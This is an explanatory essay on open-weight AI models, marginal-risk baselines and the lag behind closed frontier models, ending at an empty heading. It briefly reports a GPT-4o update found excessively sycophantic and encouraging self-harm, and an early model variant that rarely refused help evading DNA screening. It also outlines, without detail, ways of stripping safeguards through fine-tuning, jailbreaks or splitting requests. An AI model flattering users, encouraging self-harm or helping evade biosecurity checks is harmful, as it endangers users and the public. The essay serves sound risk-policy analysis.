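# Open-weight AI models near the frontier and what they mean for closed developers' safety claims

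## The safety claims at issue and the argument against them

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. A closed model is available only through services its developer controls, such as a chat application or a programming interface. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models closed. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of theirs, and Meta has published the weights of its Llama models. OpenAI also released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025.

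With each major release, a closed developer usually publishes a system card, a long document that reports tests of the model and explains why the company considers it safe enough to offer. The explanation covers only that company's product, so how much readers can learn from it about the danger to the world also depends on models the company does not control.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

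The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places AI models on a scale from closed to open. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next come access through a single application, access through a programming interface, and an interface that also lets customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples. Then comes open-weight release, followed by the release of training data and code as well. Only that last step is properly called "open source"; Llama, for instance, comes with a restrictive licence and without its training code. For misuse, the main dividing line is whether people can download the model, because a downloaded model runs on their computers instead of the developer's.

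A developer that runs a model on its own computers has considerable control over how it is used. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe the safeguards that are lost when the weights are released. Closed developers commonly use classifiers, separate programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous exchanges. A developer can publish its classifiers with the weights, but users can leave them switched off. Identity checks on customers, monitoring for misuse and account bans all require a central service, which a downloaded model doesn't have.

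A developer also can't undo the release of a model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, for which they count over 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI can't recall those copies or make anyone install a corrected version. A hosting site can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. When OpenAI released the weights, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

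A model's trained habit of refusing certain requests is part of its weights. How much protection that habit provides, compared with the classifiers around the model, varies between models and even between versions of the same model. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. On that task, therefore, nearly all of the early variant's protection came from safeguards outside the weights.

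Open release can still be justified. It lets researchers without hundreds of millions of dollars study and adapt a strong model, and it lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But a developer who wants those benefits has to be willing to accept whatever anyone can do with the weights alone.

### Inability claims and safeguard claims

Developers defend their releases with two main kinds of claims. An inability claim is that a model lacks the capability to cause, or help cause, a given severe harm. A safeguard claim is that measures around or inside a capable model keep people from misusing it.

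The vocabulary comes from work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts them into four types: the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe (inability), the measures in place prevent it from causing one (control), it behaves well although it could do harm (trustworthiness), or credible AI advisers judge it safe (deference). Claims about safeguards against misuse rely mostly on control, since classifiers and bans limit what users can get from the model. Training a model to refuse is closer to trustworthiness.

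Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, makes both kinds of claim. Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It then lists its protections: real-time classifiers, access controls for customers exempt from them, a bug bounty and threat intelligence, rapid response to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its refusals), and security against theft of the weights. In its safeguard claim, the company says it believes that catastrophic risk of this sort is "low, but still not negligible" with these protections in place.

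Anthropic then makes an inability claim about novel weapons. It says the model cannot replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need, because it has weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and poor technical calibration, and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. The evidence includes outside experts' ratings of the model's uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's, the biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert in these exercises has yet given any model a 4. This is decent evidence, though it is a judgment about capabilities that keep changing. Anthropic holds the claim "with some uncertainty" and still restricts some advanced biology research on the public model.

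Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is the public version, and Mythos is the version with looser safeguards for vetted users. They differ in safety only because Anthropic applies different protections to each. An inability claim is about the weights, so it could in principle remain true after a release, provided that it also covers modified versions of the model. A safeguard claim like Anthropic's is about a service, and if the weights were public, most of the listed measures would not apply to copies that people ran themselves.

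The kind of claim a developer needs depends on its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" and a "Critical" level in each of three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the biological levels. OpenAI gave the wording for Critical cyber capability in a September 2026 post about preparing that model for release. The wording includes the term "zero-day", which means a way of exploiting a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

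| Developer | Threshold | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | A functional substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones |
| OpenAI | High, biological | A novice pursuing a known pathogen |
| OpenAI | Critical, biological | An expert pursuing a novel pathogen |
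| OpenAI | Critical, cyber | Working zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal |

Below a threshold, an inability claim is enough. Above it the developer has to make a safeguard claim, or hold the model back.

### Why developers came to rely on safeguards

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, when, by its later account, models were nowhere near these levels. Inability was then easy to argue. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, but that if capabilities kept growing, models would eventually cross the thresholds, and developers would have to argue instead that nobody would use the dangerous capabilities to cause unacceptable harm.

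Events in biology confirmed this in less than a year. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. That August, OpenAI decided to treat the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, as it had already done with its ChatGPT agent. Developers often gave up the inability claim because they could no longer support it, even though no one had yet shown that the model was dangerous.

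In the July 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI treated all three as High in both cybersecurity and biology and reported that none reached High in AI self-improvement. In August the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, and on September 3 it released that model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first at the Critical level. By then little doubt remained about the model's cyber capability. In one trial, where OpenAI's experts supervised but were not allowed to contribute ideas, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working chain of exploits in 29 hours. The browser build turned out to lack some of the commercial product's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

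Anthropic changed course more abruptly. It first judged a Mythos-class model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were adequate, and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, it released a public version with safeguards against infrastructure hacking and sensitive biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

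Developers still make inability claims, but these now concern higher thresholds or weaker models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November 2026 assessment, which rates both new models Critical in cyber and High in biology. Only Astra reaches High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI made a broader inability claim for gpt-oss-120b, which it judged to be below High in biology and cyber even after its staff fine-tuned the model as an attacker might.

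OpenAI wrote in the Astra card that, for biological misuse at the High level, it relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans to create meaningful friction". The company worries less about a single harmful answer getting past one layer of defence because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. That seems reasonable for a hosted service, which can monitor repeated attempts and close the account, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither when someone runs it on their own hardware.

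### The argument

Suppose that every claim in these system cards is true. One can still doubt that the world is much safer for it, on the following grounds:

1. Open-weight models reach a closed model's dangerous capability within months.
2. What counts is what those open-weight models can do after modification.
3. No safeguard survives the release of weights.
4. People refused by a closed model will use an open-weight one.
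5. So one developer's safeguards change overall risk only during the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and the first open-weight model matching it.

Overall risk here means the total risk in a domain from all sources, while marginal risk means the risk that one release adds.

In a hypothetical case, a closed model becomes able in January to coach a novice through a dangerous task, and its developer's safeguards are perfect. In September, an open-weight model reaches the same level, and within days somebody posts a copy that no longer refuses. Nobody can get the coaching between January and September, but after that everyone the closed service turns away downloads the copy. The safeguards have given defenders eight months of preparation time, during which they have the capability before it is available without safeguards. If the closed developer doubles its spending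 on classifiers in October, the total risk does not change.

Premise 1 is about how soon open-weight models match closed ones on the dangerous capability in question. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail by 6 to 12 months, and Bengio and colleagues put the gap at under a year, but these figures describe general capability. The gap for the dangerous capability could be longer or shorter.

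Premise 2 is about what to measure. A developer tests a model as it ships, but an attacker can fine-tune it to remove its refusals and add skills it lacked. OpenAI agrees that a rigorous assessment of its own open-weight models should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them.

Support for premise 3 comes from Casper and colleagues, who state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so techniques against tampering can at best make the work onerous. They add that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. The premise is stronger than their statement because it excludes the possibility that the work becomes onerous enough to make attackers give up.

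Premise 4 describes substitution, in which a would-be attacker blocked by one model turns to another. No test of a model can establish this premise, because it concerns how people behave. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the worry is highly motivated malicious actors. How far the premise holds therefore depends on who the attackers are, and on whether they must modify a model themselves or can download one that someone else has already modified.

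A parallel argument applies to inability claims. Suppose a developer finds that model A cannot do some dangerous task, but model B can, and people can use B without effective safeguards. Anyone who wants the task done will then use B, without having to tamper with A, so the finding about A is weak evidence of whether the task is within an attacker's reach. B need not be an open-weight model, since a rival's poorly guarded closed service would also do. OpenAI made a related comparison when it released gpt-oss-120b. On most of its biology tests, one or more existing open models came close to the version that OpenAI had fine-tuned adversarially, and the company took this as a reason to think that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The comparison supports the release, but it also means that a low score for gpt-oss-120b was never a good guide to what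 attackers could get from open models in general.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, and they may hold in one domain and fail in another. Open-weight models might match the closed frontier in finding software flaws within a few months but take much longer in virology, or the reverse. Removing hazardous material from training data has reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but it is unclear whether the same method can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. The premises may also hold at one threshold and fail at another within a single domain. For example, an open-weight model that can help a novice with a known pathogen may still be little help to an expert designing a new one.

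## What marginal risk means and what it is measured against

When developers and governments judge a new release, they try to estimate its marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. The expected harm without it depends on the baseline, the set of existing models and tools that the release is compared with. The same model can therefore look dangerous or harmless depending on the baseline.

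### Marginal risk, absolute risk and uplift

To calculate expected harm, one multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk over time, defines risk in this way for a stated period. It adds that the result is not a fixed property of a model, because the same model can become more or less risky as the conditions of its deployment change. Write E(B) for a year's expected harm in some domain given the baseline B, and E(B + R) for the expected harm once the release R joins it. Then:

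marginal risk = E(B + R) − E(B)

Absolute risk is the total risk after a model is released. Marginal risk is the change in that total caused by the release, and it can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is usually easier to estimate. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so nobody can put a confident number on the total, but evaluators can still test whether a new model helps attackers more than an old one.

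Marginal risk should be stated in deaths or percentage points, not as a percentage of the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Uplift is only one input to marginal risk. As an invented example, suppose 100 people a year attempt some attack, and 1% succeed with the internet alone and 3% with a new model. The uplift is 2 percentage points per attempt, and the release causes up to two extra successful attacks a year. Now suppose another model, already available to all of them, also gives a 3% success rate. The new model's uplift over the internet is still 2 points, but its release causes no extra successful attacks. An uplift study also can't show how many people will attempt an attack, or whether the release will tempt more people to try.

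### Six steps for open models

Regulators in other industries have long used comparisons of this kind. GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation known by its French initials, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In a policy brief, Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others urged people to consider the risk of open models relative to closed models or older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

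Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the advice into a procedure, which they based on threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps. One of their two worked examples is the automated search for software flaws:

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the likely culprits and their resources. Here they range from individual hackers to states.
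2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report bugs, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably tell a criminal looking for flaws from a security professional doing the same.
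5. **Ask how easily society can defend against the new risk.** Language models had already extended the reach of a popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

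Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low, which was reasonable in February 2024. Closed models have since found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a major browser, so the evidence and assumptions in steps 4 to 6 are out of date.

Their other example, sexual images made without the subject's consent, led to the opposite conclusion. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, but open image models let non-experts make them of specific people, even on a phone. Closed developers could enforce guardrails against this, but users easily got around the guardrails on open models. The researchers found considerable marginal risk, real victims and few plausible defences, so the framework doesn't automatically favour release.

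They also used the six steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't establish an increase in risk by itself. In a summary for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), they called one study from MIT a cautionary tale because it made no comparison with closed models or web search.

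Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework has no way to weigh a release's benefits against its marginal risk, covers only known kinds of risk, and can't make developers, platforms and others coordinate.

### How the US government used the idea

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA, published its *Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It counted a risk as marginal only if three conditions held together:

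- The risk is greater with widely available weights than without them.
- It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technologies, such as search engines.
- It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

NTIA's first condition compares a model whose weights are public with a similar model available only through a service, while the definition at the start of this section compares a release with no release. A model that would be equally dangerous with public weights or behind a service has no marginal risk under NTIA's condition, even if the world would be much safer without it.

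NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them. Its public commenters, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, had broadly supported the marginal approach. NTIA also described two weaknesses of the approach. First, the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. Second, because researchers mostly study models that are already out, evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release.

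### One release, five baselines

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model, N, that can coach people through a dangerous task. The invented figures below give the yearly chance of a catastrophe of fixed size, so we can use the chance to compare expected harm. Attackers all have internet access and use the most helpful tool they can get.

| What attackers have besides the internet | Yearly risk without N | Yearly risk with N | Marginal risk of N |
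|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
| Existing open-weight models as released | 1.3% | 2.0% | 0.7 points |
| The same models after fine-tuning | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.2 points |
| Closed models with working safeguards | 1.1% | 2.0% | 0.9 points |
| Closed models whose safeguards fail | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0 points |

If the developer refuses to publish anything that adds more than 0.25 points, N passes in the third and fifth rows and fails in the others, although N is the same model throughout.

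Uplift studies of biological and cyber risk usually compare using a model with using the internet alone, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a similar baseline. It estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgment, then adds the models' contribution. This baseline is right for measuring how much risk AI has added in total, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if a developer withheld a particular model, since attackers would still have the others.

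Existing open-weight models make a better comparison for that purpose, but analysts have to decide whether to take them as released or after fine-tuning. An attacker who can strip the refusals from N can do the same to its predecessors, so a test that modifies only N exaggerates its marginal risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that they had fine-tuned their own model but none of the rival open ones, and so had underestimated what the rival models could do at worst. The opposite mistake is to assume that every attacker has a perfectly fine-tuned copy of every old model. For attackers who can't do the training themselves, the baseline should include modified copies only if someone has posted them.

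Marginal risk relative to closed models depends on how well their safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed release is inherently safer, and wanted analysts to examine the actual defences, including known ways around them. To represent a closed model whose safeguards fail, Wallace and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's o3 that does not refuse requests. They treated it as an upper bound on what attackers could get by jailbreaking a closed model or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. The zero in the last row is optimistic because real attackers must find a jailbreak that works and avoid losing their accounts, while a downloaded model lets them work in private for as long as they like.

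In practice, attackers can choose from all these tools, so a developer judging the effect of publishing N should compare it with everything attackers could realistically use on the day of publication, including modified copies in circulation and working jailbreaks. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk in this counterfactual sense, as the increase beyond the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose.

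Developers have not settled on one baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls their choices inconsistent and contrasts them with traditional safety management, which compares a system's risk before and after its own protections. Williams and colleagues list human performance, the company's previous model and competitors' models among the options. Alaga and Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies often leave unclear which one they mean.

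### How small increases add up

The post-AI baseline rises with every dangerous release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly risk of a catastrophe starts at 1%, each new model adds 0.2 percentage points to the existing risk, and a rule forbids any release that adds more than 0.25. Ten releases could each comply with the rule and together raise the yearly risk to 1% + (10 × 0.2%) = 3%. The rule would forbid a single model that added the same 2 points, because that is eight times the limit.

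The total risk climbs faster if the rule allows a percentage increase. If each release adds a fifth to the existing risk, ten releases raise a 1% risk to about 6.2%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of exponential growth in risk if developers use existing models as the baseline, and describes judging open-weight releases only against earlier ones as a slippery slope.

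Some of the people who make this objection work for developers of open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, but cautioned that a series of open releases could push capabilities to High or Critical levels without any single release making a clear jump. They wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well. Bengio and colleagues report that increases in risk that each look acceptable can add up to a substantial total. Williams and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called this "risk creep".

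Noisy tests make the problem worse. Some of the gpt-oss evaluations had confidence intervals several percentage points wide, so a series of small improvements could each have gone undetected.

The individual estimates can still be correct, as they are in the example, where each release adds 0.2 points. The mistake is to treat a small marginal risk as enough to make a release acceptable. Total risk can also fall if defences improve, and a second model with the same abilities as the first may add very little, because an attacker needs only one. Risk accumulates when successive models are more capable, easier to use or more widely available, and defenders don't keep up.

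A cruder criticism rejects marginal risk altogether. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical laboratory doing gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Its author objects to the idea that a developer need only worry about what it adds to a danger others are already creating. But a correct calculation of marginal risk would not excuse such a laboratory. If an identical one already exists and accidents are independent, opening the second raises the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1% to 1.99%, an increase nearly as large as the second laboratory's own accident risk. A second AI model may add little to misuse because attackers can substitute one for the other, but an accident at one laboratory doesn't take the place of an accident at another. Williams and colleagues point out that harms such as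 bad health advice probably grow with the number of users, whatever competitors have released.

In the comments on *marginal risk is bs*, the author says the real target is institutions' use of marginal risk to justify unacceptable risks. That is a better criticism and is close to the accumulation objection.

One reply is to fix the baseline at a certain date. In the example, the first release adds 0.2 percentage points to the original 1% and passes, but the second brings the total increase to 0.4 points and fails. A developer that releases later may find this unfair. If nine models are already out, the tenth is counted as adding 2 points, even though withholding it would prevent only 0.2. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers at least say which baseline they use, share more information about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

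An absolute cap limits total risk directly. Under a 2% cap, five releases in the example would use up the whole allowance, and the sixth would exceed it. *CENTRY* applies a related idea to individual AI systems, giving each component a "risk budget". A global cap would be harder to run because it requires an estimate of total risk, which marginal analysis avoids. It would also reward developers who used up the allowance early.

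Both rules have little effect if only one developer follows them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. They propose tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety. Such shared limits would address accumulation most directly because they would also apply to later releases, but they would work only if the developers most inclined to ignore them took part.

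### When a developer helped to create the baseline

A baseline treats other developers' models as given, which is questionable when a closed developer's own work helps to produce them. Open developers can use distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and can learn from methods that closed companies publish. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in closed systems often inform open-source research, and that closed developers also use techniques from open-source work.

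Consider again the hypothetical closed model with perfect safeguards, which an open-weight model matched in September. The closed service itself adds no risk. But suppose the open-weight developer learned from the closed model and would otherwise have taken until the following March to match it. If the open-weight model adds risk at an invented rate of 0.6 points a year, arriving six months early adds 0.3 points. That increase is part of the closed release's marginal risk because it would not have happened without that release. The closed model therefore exceeds a limit of 0.25 points, even though nobody has misused it.

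Suppose that in October the closed developer wants to relax its safeguards, arguing that attackers already have the open-weight model. The comparison may be accurate, since stricter safeguards can't undo that model's release. But the developer can't claim it had no part in creating the baseline. If it uses the same reasoning for its next model, it should also count the open-weight successor that its next model may cause to be released sooner.

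The strength of this objection depends on how much the closed release helped the open-weight model. The objection fails if the open-weight model would have appeared in September anyway, but it is serious if distillation saved its makers a year. Evidence on distillation is therefore relevant to this objection as well as to the length of the lag. The timing of a closed release, the access it gives and the methods its developer publishes may all affect the baseline for later decisions.

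Expectations can create a similar dependence before anyone has released a model. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models and each expects the other to release. Each includes the other's model in its baseline, finds that its own adds almost no risk, and releases it, even though the risk would be lower if neither did. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that counting competitors' expected systems could make each company reckless partly because it expects the others to be. A developer can avoid this by leaving unreleased models out of its baseline or by agreeing with its competitors on a common limit.

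### Matching the depth of testing to the release

A 2026 proposal uses marginal risk to decide how thoroughly developers should test open-weight models. It comes from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the company that makes the GLM models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort releases by comparing them with the closed frontier:

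| Capability of the release | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Exceeds the closed frontier | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Matches the closed frontier | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Falls well below it | Simplified tests and self-governance by the community and industry |

This directs effort to the releases most likely to give attackers something new, and it spares small developers needless work. But closed frontier models are a suitable baseline only to the extent that attackers can use them for harm. If the safeguards on closed models work, an open-weight model well below the frontier may still be the most dangerous model attackers can get. Giving it the lightest treatment would then be a mistake, which a comparison with other open-weight models would reveal.

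Tse and colleagues supplement the comparison with fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, and would suspend any release that crosses them. They would set lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't control what happens after release. They also want developers to retest after material changes and periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities calls for a different threshold. In their scheme, the danger a society can absorb depends on its defences, so a capability that is tolerable in a well-prepared society may be unacceptable in a less prepared one.

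## How far open-weight models trail closed ones in general capability

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier on one broad index of benchmark scores. Tests that developers can't see in advance have usually shown longer lags, of six to ten months. On either kind of test, open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year in general capability, which covers coding, mathematics, science and reasoning. Premise 1 of the argument is about dangerous capability, where the lag can differ. In cybersecurity it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI.

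### Months and points

The lag in months is the time since a closed model first matched today's best open-weight model. The gap in points is the difference in score between the best open-weight model and the best closed model on the same day. Either can change without the other. If nobody releases a model for three months, the lag grows by three months while the gap in points stays the same. If a closed developer then releases a much better model, the gap in points jumps but the lag doesn't change.

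Both measures need a scale that covers several years, and no single benchmark provides one. New models soon answer nearly everything on an old benchmark, and old models score close to zero on a new one. Epoch's solution is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which fits one statistical model to scores on many benchmarks. Each AI model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is:

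score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the known scores at once. It can then compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, uses a simpler version that drops the slope and treats every question separately. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

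In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, Epoch repeated the analysis for the year so far and found an average lag of four months and 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11 points), which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To measure the lag in months, Epoch took the best open-weight model on each day and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better.

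The estimated lag depends on what "significantly" means. Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This threshold is generous to open-weight models, because one that comes out ahead only 5% of the time is probably weaker. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months. The six-month figure is better for estimating when attackers will probably have a closed model's abilities.

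Later measurements on public indexes mostly show a shorter lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a gap of five ECI points on September 1. It also estimates a lag of 4.4 months based on the work of METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Hugging Face's fall report put the lag at two to five months, according to *Open source* by the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI.

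The newest figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares models using an index built by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight release, Raschka counted how many days earlier a public closed model had first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

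All these lags are measured from past releases, so they do not establish how long open-weight developers will take to match a closed model released today. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison on December 3 with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That lead will not count towards any measured lag until an open-weight model closes it.

### The releases that set the gap

The table pairs each main open-weight release with a closed model of about the same capability. Besides the sources above, it uses CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and results that Amazon (2026) published with its open-weight model, Ergo. The rows are based on different tests, so a difference of a month or two between them means little.

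| Open-weight model | Weights released | Closed model of similar level | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 4 months | Raschka |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 7 months | ECI scores from Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 10 months | ECI scores from Epoch AI |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | o3-mini (January 2025) | 6 months | ECI scores from Epoch AI |
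| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 3 months | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 4 months | One coding benchmark, run by Amazon |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 2 months | Raschka |
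| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 6 months | Raschka |

DeepSeek R1 was the first open-weight model to rival OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of the famous releases that followed did not raise the top ECI score among open models. Kimi K2, which answered without such long reasoning, scored well below the May 2025 version of R1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored slightly below that version of R1 and about five points below an updated Qwen3 that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier.

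The updated Qwen3 scored 145.8, only 1.5 points below OpenAI's o3, which was then three months old. Open-weight progress then slowed. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 146.5 in December 2025, when the best closed models already scored about 154. Moonshot narrowed the gap somewhat with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 (148.2) and Kimi K2.6 in April (151.6).

Open-weight models have been catching up faster since July 2026. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with 3 trillion parameters, through its own service (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). That day Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face twelve days later. By December 4 the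 model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on that index (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new flagships in between.

Few people can run a model with 3 trillion parameters on their own equipment, so most users have to rent a cluster or use a hosting company. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which is very popular but far from the frontier, has about a hundredth as many parameters and, in compressed form, fits on one good graphics card. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware trail the frontier by a year or less. That longer lag is the relevant one for an attacker who wants to work at home without a hosting company.

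### Why the estimates differ

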